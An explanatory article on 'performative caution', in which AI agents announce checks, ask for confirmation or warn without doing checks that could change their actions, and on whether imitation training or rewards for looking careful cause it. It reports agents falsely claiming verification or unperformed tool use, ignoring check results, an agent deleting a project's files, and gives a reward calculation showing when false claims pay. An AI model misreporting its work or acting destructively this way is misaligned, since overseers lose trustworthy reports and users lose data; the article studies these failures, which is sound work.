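# Performative caution: AI agents that copy the signs of careful work without doing the checks

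## What performative caution is and how agents learn from demonstrations

Performative caution is a failure in which an AI agent shows the signs of careful work without doing a check that could change what it does next. These signs, or markers of care, include announcing checks, asking for confirmation and giving warnings. The term applies whether or not the agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose someone tells an agent to delete an old database table. In run A, the agent writes "let me check that nothing uses this", queries the database for anything that depends on the table, finds a monthly billing report that still reads it, and stops. In run B, on an identical database, the agent writes the same sentence and deletes the table without checking. A manager who read only that sentence in each run would have no reason to trust one run more than the other.

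Here, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop through tools, such as a command line or a database connection. The model writes text, which may include a tool call, which is a command or query in a fixed format. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the call, logs it, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026), the technical report on a web-research agent, divides each pass through this loop into a thought (free-form reasoning), an action (the tool call) and an observation (the tool's output). In run B, the agent promises a check in a thought but takes no action to carry it out.

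The deletion changes the system's state, which is its actual tables, files, permissions and running processes at that moment. A tool call that changes the state is a consequential action. The dependency query only reads the state, so an agent can run it at almost no risk, while the deletion may be impossible to undo. A working check is an inspection of the state whose result can change what the agent does next, so checking that the command is well formed is not enough. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on screening agents' actions before they run, describes a screen that judges only whether an action as written can run validly and unambiguously. A well-formed command to delete the table would presumably pass even if a billing report depended on that table.

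### Learning to act from recorded sessions

Developers commonly teach a model to work as an agent through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or a stronger model doing tasks with tools. The model learns to predict the demonstrator's next action, an approach robotics researchers call behavioral cloning.

Take run A as a demonstration. The developers lay out the whole session as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words): the request, the sentence about checking, the query, the query's result, the decision to stop. The model works through the sequence from the left and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01. An optimizer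 then adjusts the model's weights slightly to bring the total down, and the process repeats over thousands of sessions. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains tool-using models on 30,395 demonstrations, minimizes the average over all sessions of this sum:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \, \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of one recorded session, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a token, given everything before it. The factor $m_t$ is 1 for every token the agent wrote (its reasoning, tool calls and final answer) and 0 for tokens in the user's request and the tool results. Those tokens stay in the context, so the model can use them to predict what the agent wrote afterwards, but it is not trained to predict them.

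The usual reason for leaving tool results out of the training targets is that the model should get them by calling the tool, not write them itself. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training such models, warns that a model trained to predict tool output learns to write what a tool would probably have returned instead of calling it. A browser agent trained this way invents page contents, field values and confirmation screens. The training loss still falls smoothly, so the training dashboard doesn't show the problem.

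In run A, this objective gives equal weight to every token the agent wrote. The words "let me check that nothing uses this" count as much, token for token, as the query that does the checking, and no term in the sum measures whether the final decision depended on the query's result. The model also runs no checks during training. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* explains that no tool executes at this stage, because the developers collected the observations beforehand and supply them as context. The true list of dependencies therefore follows the query in the recording even if the model would have skipped the query on its own. The objective penalizes the model for assigning low probability to the demonstrator's words, but not for deleting a table.

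A model can still learn a working check this way. The query's result is in the context when the model predicts the demonstrator's next move. If the recordings show the demonstrator both deleting after an empty result and stopping after the query finds a dependency, a model that ignores the result will predict badly and have a higher loss. If the recordings don't contain both outcomes, the model may fall into causal confusion, which is learning to act on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what caused it.

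Some researchers think the standard loss neglects tool results. *ACC* (2026), a paper on training models with long contexts, calls this a "supervision blind spot" because a token in a tool result influences the weights only indirectly, through the agent-written tokens that come later. *ACC* concludes that the model never learns to combine evidence scattered over several turns. That seems too strong, since this indirect influence is how a model would learn to stop after finding a dependency.

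Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, ran the comparison. They fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 recorded command-line sessions, in which tool output made up about 45% of the tokens. Write $L_{\text{agent}}$ for the summed loss on the $n_{\text{agent}}$ tokens that the agent wrote, and $L_{\text{tool}}$ for the summed loss on the $n_{\text{tool}}$ tokens of tool output. Zhang and colleagues combined the two with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

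$$L_{\text{total}} = \frac{L_{\text{agent}} + \lambda L_{\text{tool}}}{n_{\text{agent}} + \lambda n_{\text{tool}}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the standard practice, and $\lambda = 1$ counts both kinds of token equally. Standard fine-tuning left the models worse at predicting terminal output than they were before. Training on the output prevented this without causing the collapse that Verma's warning might suggest. The two versions of the smaller model solved 4.5% and 4.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, on a single attempt. After further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, the version trained on output solved 7.2%, against 5.6% for the other. When trained on output, the larger model solved fewer tasks on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more when allowed sixteen attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

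These figures don't measure caution, since an agent could be poor at predicting what a command will print and still read the output carefully. But the standard recipe appears to make agents worse at anticipating the effects of their commands, so they have more need to check before running one.

### Four forms

The simplest form is run B, where the agent announces a check and never runs it. In *The Verification Step Your Agent Pretended to Perform*, an engineer's blog post, Pan (2026) describes a case where the false claim comes afterwards. A prompt tells the model to verify something before answering, and the log contains the word "verified", but a week later someone discovers that the verification never happened for any request. Under the scoring guide in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for comparing agents' plans with their actions, scorers look for planned steps that the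 agent skipped without saying so and name the tool call each step needed.

That method fails when the agent runs the check and ignores the result. Suppose that in run C, the agent queries the dependencies, the result lists the billing report, and the next call deletes the table anyway. Every planned step has its tool call. The cause may sometimes lie in the harness rather than the model's training. To save space, the agent in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* keeps its full record of thoughts and actions but only the five most recent tool results. The MiroMind Team reports that this barely reduces performance on research tasks. If an agent with the same memory deleted the table ten steps after its query, it would still have the query and its own sentence about checking, but no longer the result.

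Requests for confirmation can be empty in two ways. An agent may ask regardless of risk, whether it is about to list a folder or delete a table, so the user can't tell from the request which actions are risky and gets into the habit of clicking yes. Or it may write "shall I go ahead?" and issue the deletion in the same turn, before the user can reply.

Finally, an agent may give warnings regardless of hazard, as when it attaches "this cannot be undone" to a query that only reads data. It can also give an accurate warning without changing what it does next. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) reports that models often answer yes when asked whether a command that wipes a whole disk is dangerous, yet tend to miss such risks in a concrete session, or even take the risky action themselves when working as agents. So a model's correct description of a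 danger is weak evidence that its next tool call will avoid it.

### State sensitivity

All four forms leave the agent's words in place, so a definition that relied on the words would be of little use. State sensitivity relies on the action. It is the probability that the agent acts when the state is safe, minus the probability that it acts when the state is unsafe, with the request $r$ unchanged:

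$$S = P(\text{act} \mid \text{safe state}, r) - P(\text{act} \mid \text{unsafe state}, r)$$

"Act" means carrying out the consequential action, here the deletion. Runs A and B are single outcomes, so they can't show how likely each agent is to act. The invented figures below are for a hundred runs of each agent on each of two databases, which differ only in whether the billing report reads the table. Two other agents are included for comparison.

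| Agent | Deletes when nothing uses the table | Deletes when the billing report uses it | State sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent of run A | 98% | 3% | 0.95 |
| The agent of run B | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| An agent that checks without announcing it | 98% | 3% | 0.95 |
| An agent that never deletes anything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The silent checker rightly scores as well as the agent in run A, because saying "let me check" does not protect data. The bottom row shows why the measure should be read alongside the two rates used to calculate it. An agent that refuses everything is as insensitive to the state as one that deletes everything, though it does a different kind of damage. The same subtraction works for warnings and requests for confirmation, using the rate of the marker instead of the rate of the action. If an agent warns equally often in safe and unsafe states, its warnings carry no information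 about the hazard.

A single transcript usually cannot reveal any of this, especially if the deletion was safe. If nothing uses the table being deleted, the log shows the sentence about checking, the query, an empty result and the deletion. Run A's agent would produce that log, and so would run C's agent, which runs the same query but would have deleted the table whatever the result. If both delete in 98% of safe cases, the log is equally likely to come from either, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart. One run is much more informative when the billing report does use the table. Using the listed rates, and assuming run C's agent deletes as often as run B's, a deletion is then about 33 times as likely from the agent that ignores its results as from the one that uses them (98% against 3%).

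Run B is easier to catch because the query is missing from the log in any state. A reader still has to check whether the agent had seen the list of dependencies earlier in the session.

The same ambiguity gets into training data. A developer who keeps only the sessions that ended well will keep both kinds of check, because sessions with either kind end well when the state is safe.

Performative caution is easy to confuse with three other failures. The first is factual hallucination, but Pan distinguishes inventing a fact about the world from claiming a check that never ran, which is inventing a fact about the agent's own process. The second is deliberate lying, which requires an intent to mislead, whereas an agent can write "let me check" out of habit without that intent. The third is excessive refusal, in which an agent declines safe actions, whereas the agent in run B takes an unsafe one.

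### The cost of an uninspected state

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traced the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to repair copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten of eleven tasks went without trouble.

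The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but point to other locations on the disk. The script followed the junctions and emptied the folders they pointed to, leaving the junctions in place. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the rest, according to the developer, to the working project. The script also damaged the local history in Git, the version-control system that might have restored the files, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. When the script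 had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The figures are the developer's own, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mistook the links for actual folders. It could have discovered the error with an ordinary directory listing in the Windows command prompt, which labels junctions. The incident shows the damage an agent can do by acting without first inspecting the state of the system, but it doesn't prove performative caution. Neither Antipov nor InternetUA mentions an announced check that the agent skipped or a result that it ignored, and an agent that made no show of care and did not think of junctions would have done the same damage.

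## The view that copying demonstrations causes it

One explanation of performative caution is that behavioral cloning causes it. A model trained on demonstrations learns to predict what a careful person wrote and did. If that person nearly always says "let me check", checks, and then carries on as planned, the model can predict almost every step without using what the check found. On this view, performative caution can arise even if nobody rewards the agent for looking careful and all the demonstrators really checked.

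The idea is older than language agents and comes from research on robots and self-driving cars, where learners that closely matched their teachers on recorded data still drove or walked badly.

### The brake light

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two hypothetical neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. The light only comes on once the car is braking, so a pedestrian stepping into the road does not make A brake.

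Training doesn't correct this mistake because braking lasts for many frames. The light is already on in every frame of a stop except the first, so it predicts braking almost perfectly. De Haan and colleagues explain this with a causal graph, in which $X^t$ is everything the learner can observe at time $t$ and $A^t$ is the expert's action. Some parts of $X^t$, such as the pedestrian, cause $A^t$, while nuisance variables, such as the light, have no influence on it. But the previous moment, $Z^t = (X^{t-1}, A^{t-1})$, influences all of $X^t$. The pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there, and that braking turned on the light. So the light and the pedestrian appear together in the recordings, and either one predicts the driver's next action.

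Once the learner takes over, its own actions produce the observations that follow, so the light no longer reliably indicates a pedestrian. An intervention would have shown earlier that the light doesn't cause braking, because the human driver would not brake if someone switched it on by hand.

Recordings alone may not be enough to tell a cause from a nuisance variable. In MountainCar, a simple simulated driving task, de Haan and colleagues added a nuisance variable, the expert's previous action, to the inputs and measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action. The previous action carried 0.654 bits, between the two real causes (0.377 and 0.707 bits). Once they took the previous moment into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits. By a standard statistical test, none of them would then have counted as a cause.

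Their main experiment used five tasks: MountainCar, a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that some networks were also given the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks ended with almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's score, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to get there, or never did. In Pong, the networks given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than the others but played worse.

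The extra information in those tests was artificial, so de Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by a group led by Dequan Wang. It compared two driving networks, only one of which received the car's past positions. That network predicted recorded driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989). But when it drove in the game, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot between runs.

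Cloning seems to be more at fault than the extra input. De Haan and colleagues also tried a method in which the learner practises in the environment and training compares its behavior with the expert's. With that method, seeing the previous action made no significant difference.

Newer robots still make this kind of mistake. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, taught a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup and put it under a machine. When the cup always stood beside a bowl in the demonstrations, arms trained with existing methods could learn to head for the bowl, and then fail when the bowl was gone. Dai and colleagues blame the demonstrations, which show a robot what the person did but not why. A log in which a query comes before a deletion also records what was done but not why.

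### Copycat agents

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the version of causal confusion that they consider most common. When a car waits at a red light and then drives off on green, the recorded actions might be brake, brake, brake, throttle, throttle, throttle. The rule "repeat the previous action" gets every step right except one, but a car that followed it would never leave the junction. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and they expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can work out the previous action from what it sees.

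To look for it, they cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each clone the two latest observations. They then trained a separate network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine. For all six robots, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. For Half-Cheetah, a running robot, the errors were 0.098 and 0.030. Some of the Half-Cheetah clones never started moving. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned.

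These results are more mixed than the brake-light story. A single observation doesn't show how fast a joint is moving, and clones that saw two observations did better than clones that saw one in five of the six tasks. But the copying still held them back. On Hopper, Wen and colleagues trained a variant that discarded leftover information about the previous action. Its error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times as large (0.0095 against 0.0009), yet it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). Developers choosing between the two by their error on held-out demonstrations would have picked the one that performed worse.

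In driving research, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still treats the problem as a significant challenge for systems that learn from recorded trips.

A language agent meets one of Wen and colleagues' two conditions by design, because its earlier words and commands stay in its context verbatim and it doesn't have to reconstruct them from camera frames. Some harnesses, such as MiroThinker's, keep the agent's words in context longer than the evidence. Whether an agent meets the other condition depends on the demonstrations, particularly how often the demonstrator checked something and then did what they had already planned to do.

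### A thousand deletions

The training signal for using the result of a check can be weak. Suppose a developer has 1,000 demonstrations of someone deleting old database tables. In each one, the demonstrator writes a sentence about checking, runs a query to find anything that still uses the table, and reads the result. In 980 of them the query finds nothing, and the demonstrator deletes the table. In the other 20 it finds something, and the demonstrator stops.

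Compare two models at the point where the demonstrator either deletes or stops. One model reads the query's result and always predicts the right choice, so its loss there is zero. The other ignores the result. The best it can do is to give "delete" a probability of 0.98 every time, which produces an average loss per run of

$$-(0.98 \ln 0.98 + 0.02 \ln 0.02) \approx 0.098 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ignoring the check increases the loss by about 0.098 nats per run, or 98 nats over the whole dataset.

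Suppose the sentence about checking has twenty tokens and the loss on each token is 1 nat at the start of training, meaning that the model gives the right token a probability of about 37%. Learning to write the sentence lowers the loss by up to 20 nats per run, roughly 200 times as much as learning to use the result. The loss in *Davinci-Tool* would give both kinds of reduction the same weight per nat.

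The ratio of 200 describes what the model gains most from early in training, but it doesn't predict how the final model will behave. Once the model has memorized the sentence, those tokens contribute almost nothing more, and the model can still reduce its loss by 98 nats. That reduction is also concentrated, because in each of the 20 stopped runs the careless model has a loss of 3.9 nats at a single decision. This is a clear signal if training continues long enough for the model to learn from it.

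The ratio also depends on how well the model already predicts the sentence about checking. A pretrained model has seen "let me check" many times, and if the loss starts at only 0.1 nats per token, the ratio falls to about 20. What the demonstrator writes after stopping also changes the ratio. People who stop usually say why, and an explanation such as "the billing report still reads this table" is hard to predict without the query's result. If ten tokens in the explanation each have 3 nats more loss for a model that ignored the result, that adds 30 nats to each stopped run, or 0.6 nats per run on average. With the original figure for the sentence about checking, the ratio is then about 29. Training therefore favors reading the result more strongly when demonstrators write down what they found.

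Filtering changes the result completely. In the 20 stopped runs the table is still there at the end, so an automatic test for whether the agent completed the task may mark them as failures, and the developer may throw them out. The total loss at the decision then looks like this:

| Training set | Model that reads the result | Model that ignores the result |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 runs | 0 | 98 nats |
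| The 980 runs that ended in deletion | 0 | 0 |

In the filtered set, a deletion follows every check. The two models fit this set equally well, even though one has a state sensitivity of 1 and the other has a state sensitivity of 0. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Developers do filter by outcome. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools to answer questions about images, keeps only completed sessions that end in a correct answer. The filter probably does little harm there, because the questions have right answers and a committee of eight models also scores each step. In system administration, though, the right outcome is sometimes to change nothing. A filter for finished tasks removes those sessions, which are the ones in which the check made a difference.

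This calculation accounts for an agent that runs its query and ignores the result, but not for one that announces a check and never runs it. In all 1,000 demonstrations, a query follows the sentence announcing the check, so a faithful clone would run the query too. An agent would learn to skip it only if some demonstrations announced a check with no visible check afterward.

### Experts who know more than the record shows

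Demonstrators produce records like that whenever they rely on something outside the log. Leo Gao discussed the general problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. A person who knows more than the model asks fewer questions than the model should. A model trained to copy that person learns to ask just as rarely, and when it doesn't ask, it has to guess what the person knew.

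Suppose an engineer who has looked after a database for years gets 100 requests to delete tables. She knows from memory that 90 of the tables are unused and 10 are in use. Without running a query, she deletes the 90, writing "checked, nothing uses this" each time, and declines the other 10. Her sessions record the requests but not what she remembers. If the wording of the requests doesn't indicate which tables are in use, the best prediction a model trained on those sessions can make is a 0.9 probability of "delete" for every table. On 100 new requests with the same mix, it would on average delete 9 of the 10 tables still in use, and it would include her sentence with every deletion.

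Gao puts the argument in one line of probability. Let $x$ be the demonstrator's action and $h$ whatever the demonstrator knew that the model cannot see:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

A model that has learned $P(x)$ and samples an action from it behaves as if it had picked a value of $h$ at random, in proportion to how common each value is, and then acted with the confidence of someone who had observed that value. Gao is most worried that nothing in the output shows that the model guessed. Developers could try to put everything the demonstrator knew into the context, but if they forget something, the output won't show that it's missing.

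A clone can also lack a skill, rather than a fact about the database. In another of Gao's examples, a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely picks up a calculator. A clone that is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator just as rarely and get more sums wrong.

A model can also know more than its demonstrator. It will then collect information it doesn't need and discard it to reach the same decision as the demonstrator. Gao considers this less dangerous, and mostly a waste of resources. The check is still empty, because its result cannot change what happens next, and someone reading the log could easily mistake it for diligence.

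The post contains no experiment. Its real example is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 make up facts, which could have other causes. The argument also applies less to demonstrations that another model produced in the same harness, because that model doesn't have years of experience with the database. But a stronger teacher model can still need fewer tools than its student. *ToolVision* addresses this mismatch by building its tool demonstrations mainly from questions that the student model fails without help.

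### When a model's own words count as evidence

An agent that has written "verified" without verifying anything might still recover if it treated its own sentence as unsupported. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why a model trained to predict recorded sessions tends not to treat it that way.

They start with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The expert finds the prize in every recording, so the model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain it. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats its own pick like the expert's, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

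The expert's choice carried information about the prize because it was based on the expert's knowledge. The model's choice isn't based on that knowledge, so it doesn't carry the same information. In the notation of causal inference, the model computes $P(\text{prize} \mid a)$, where $a$ is the choice, when it should compute $P(\text{prize} \mid do(a))$. The $do$ marks $a$ as an intervention, meaning that it is set from outside and provides no evidence about what came before it.

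With repeated choices the error can feed on itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls an arm and gets nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the odds that this arm is the best one, compared with any particular other arm, change by a factor of

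$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2$$

A failed pull should cut the odds that this arm is the best to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own choice of arm as if an expert had made it, and an expert would be six times as likely to pull this arm if it were the best. The odds therefore double after a failed pull. In one of three simulated runs, the model pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times out of twenty, although only five of its twenty pulls paid out. A second run also settled on a wrong arm, and the third found the right one. When the simulation stopped counting the model's own pulls as evidence, all three runs settled on the best arm.

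Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, which generate text by predicting what follows the context, including words they wrote themselves. In the recordings of careful work, "verified, nothing uses this table" usually comes after a real query with an empty result, so the sentence is good evidence that the table is safe to delete. If an agent writes the sentence out of habit, the most probable continuation is still to delete the table and report that all went well, just as it would be after a real check. So a single unsupported claim of verification early in a session can lead to consequential actions later.

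Ortega and colleagues argue that when hidden knowledge guided the expert, ordinary training on demonstrations leaves this bias in place, however large the model is and however much data it gets. They say the bias is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A list of dependencies in the context does that, so the effect should matter most in sessions where the agent never ran the query. Their evidence is the slot machine and an invented conversation with a fast-food assistant that keeps forgetting the menu. They didn't measure how large the effect is in a trained agent.

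### Evidence from trained agents

A few studies and reports describe real systems that copied completions or the signs of careful work. Their models learned in different ways, which determines how strongly each study or report supports this view.

The clearest case of cloning comes from robotics. In *GAMMA*, Yudong Liu, Yueqian Lin and colleagues (2026) built a memory system for a simulated robot arm that must do tasks such as pressing a button after an object has passed a given number of times. The "writer", a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), watches the camera frames and logs events in short sentences. A second model plans from this log. The team fine-tuned the writer on log lines derived from a planner with privileged access to the simulation, so this was behavioral cloning. In use, the writer logged some actions as complete when they would usually have finished,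 whether or not they had happened. For example, it would log that the arm had pressed the first button while the unpressed button was still in view.

The team then added a program that blocked each claim that a button had been pressed until the camera frames confirmed it. Success rose from 57% to 84% on one button-pressing task and from 13% to 36% on a harder version. The team had kept a completion line in the training data only where the frames from that moment showed visible motion, so careless data does not explain the premature claims. The writer still learned the usual timing of these lines, even though the examples included the visual evidence.

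A larger model did not help much either. *GAMMA* compares versions with 9 billion and 0.8 billion parameters. On the easier button task, switching off all the program's checks lowered the larger version's performance by 26 percentage points and the smaller one's by 23. Cloning is the most likely cause of the premature claims, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because it includes no writer trained in another way on the same task.

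Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled test on language agents in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on recorded sessions in three text environments covering household chores, science experiments and online shopping. At several points during training, they took a recorded situation and replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, if the recorded shopper chose the blue version of a product, the new task might be to buy the red one. A model that still chose blue was repeating the demonstration. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often the longer they trained.

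One part of the study comes very close to performative caution. To test whether it would help if the demonstrators restated the task before acting, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on sessions in which GPT-5.4 did so. The model learned to restate the task but still carried on with recorded actions that no longer fitted. In one example, it was holding a phone, correctly wrote that the task was to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone in a drawer.

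These models, however, neglected their instructions, whereas performative caution is about neglecting the state of the system. During fine-tuning, their attention to the task description fell, but their attention to the latest observation rose. An agent like that might read a list of dependencies carefully but overlook an instruction not to delete anything. The results fit a broader claim that cloning teaches a model to neglect whatever the demonstrations make redundant. The latest observation usually helped to predict the next action in those three environments, but the query's result hardly ever does in the thousand deletions.

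Liu and colleagues also tested finished models without further training. They replaced the task with the meaningless string "xxxx" and told the models that they could ask for clarification. In the household environment, GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, acted anyway in 81% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% where the situation suggested an obvious next step and 29% where it left a choice open. In some responses, the model pointed out that the task was missing and then went ahead. The test cannot show which stage of training is responsible, because a commercial model goes through many.

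The case most like everyday software work is an anecdote. In TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development company Quarterback, describes a coding agent whose harness compressed old steps into short summaries. In long sessions, the agent began to report closing issues that were still open, without having called any tool. The developers suspected that it was losing track of what it had done, so they added a line to each summary listing the tools it had used. The agent then started to write these lines itself, again without calling the tools. The harness stored the invented lines alongside the real ones, where they served as further examples for the agent to copy.

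This is close to the loop that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which the agent treats its own unsupported claims as evidence. But the article describes no retraining. The agent copied the pattern from its context, and in fresh sessions it called its tools correctly. So the story shows that a model can pick up markers of care as a pattern of text, but it provides little evidence about demonstrations used in fine-tuning. It is also one founder's account, with no failure rate or model name.

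Some studies have measured copying from context, but only in very small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small language-model agents repeat a tool call that has just failed. In five models with 0.14 to 1.24 billion parameters, it finds that the effect of copying is 2.5 to 10 times as large as the effect of the error message's meaning. In the largest model, it is about 3 times as large. These results give little basis for predicting what a model hundreds of times bigger would do.

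### Small control tasks and large language models

The best-controlled evidence for this view comes from small networks that learned simple control tasks only from demonstrations. Learning Pong from recordings doesn't teach a network what a paddle is for. If a digit on the screen predicts the next move, nothing in the training leads the network to rely on the ball instead. In several of the experiments, the researchers added the misleading cue themselves.

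A large language model, by contrast, has been trained on incident reports, manuals and arguments about why people should look before they delete things. Before any fine-tuning, it probably predicts that a careful engineer will stop when a query finds a dependency. This prior knowledge matters most in the filtered dataset, because the demonstrations there fit both policies equally well and can't determine which one the model learns. The 980 clear runs contain no dependencies, so they don't directly train the model to change what it does when it finds one.

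That objection seems to me the strongest one, but it has a gap.

The objection has force, but it assumes that fine-tuning on clear runs doesn't change how the model behaves in other situations. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses everywhere, so training that makes deletion more likely after every query in the dataset may also make it more likely after a query that finds something. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens. Fine-tuning made their models worse at changing their actions when the task changed, even though the models were pretrained and the training examples came with complete task descriptions. Tang, Li and Li found that knowing about a danger also doesn't guarantee acting on it.

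A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on sets of demonstrated deletions that differ only in the share where the demonstrator stops, from none to half, and measure each copy's state sensitivity. Sensitivity should rise with that share if copying is the main cause, and be about the same across copies if prior knowledge matters more. None of the studies above ran this test.

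Even a clear result would not show that demonstrations are the only cause. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Its attention to the task description fell too, and by the end of training it stuck more often to actions that no longer suited the task.

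## The view that rewarding the look of care causes it

A rival explanation is that performative caution comes from a later stage of training. After fine-tuning an agent on demonstrations, developers usually train it with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores each attempt. If the grader sees the agent's report but not everything the agent did, it can only reward careful work by rewarding the signs of it. The agent can write "I checked that nothing uses this table" in about a dozen tokens, without making the tool call, spending the time or risking finding a problem.

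Rewarding the look of care would explain why an agent announces a check without running it, which copying explains badly. In the thousand deletions, a query followed every announced check, so an agent that copied them faithfully would run the query too. An agent rewarded for looking careful has a reason to stop running the query but keep announcing the check.

### What a false claim earns

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights in the direction

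$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\sum_{t} m_t \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward for a run and $b$ is the average reward for comparable runs. The sum is built from the same terms as the fine-tuning loss, but the agent has now written the session itself. If a run scores above average, every token the agent wrote in it becomes more likely, including a false "verified". Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, point out that developers often give a single reward for a whole run, which can reinforce steps along the way that nobody validated.

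This example uses invented numbers to illustrate when an agent gets more reward by falsely claiming to have run a check. An agent in training gets requests to delete database tables. A confident report that mentions a check gets a reward of 1, whether the agent deleted the table or gave a good reason to stop. A report admitting that the agent didn't check gets 0.6. A false claim gets 0 if the grader notices, which happens with probability $q$, and 1 otherwise. Running the check lowers the reward by 0.05, perhaps because the developers penalize long runs.

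The agent that checks gets a reward of $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. The agent that only claims to have checked gets $1 - q$ on average, where $q$ is the chance that the grader catches the skipped check, so it gets more whenever $q$ is below 0.05. In the thousand deletions, 2% of the tables were in use. A grader that never opened the log but spotted every broken billing report would catch a skipped check only 2% of the time, so the average reward for the false claim would be 0.98, compared with 0.95 for checking.

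The second column of figures below is for a check that costs 0.5, such as reading two hundred files.

| What the agent does | Reward when the check costs 0.05 | Reward when the check costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and says so | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Claims a skipped check, and the grader notices 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claims a skipped check, and the grader notices 45% of the time | 0.55 | 0.55 |
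| Admits that it skipped the check | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A grader that is moderately good at catching false claims is enough to make checking the agent's best option when the check takes little effort. If the check takes a lot of effort, checking is never the best option, and a stricter grader would only lead the agent to admit that it didn't check instead of falsely claiming that it did.

The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this, but it must occasionally make a false claim for training to reinforce. Suppose it does so in 1% of runs and checks in the rest, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward behavior by $e^{0.03}$, where 0.03 is the difference in reward. False claims would make up half of all runs after about 153 rounds. If they started at one run in 10,000, it would take about 307 rounds, or twice as long. A rare habit left over from copying could be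 enough to start the process, so both explanations may be right about the same agent.

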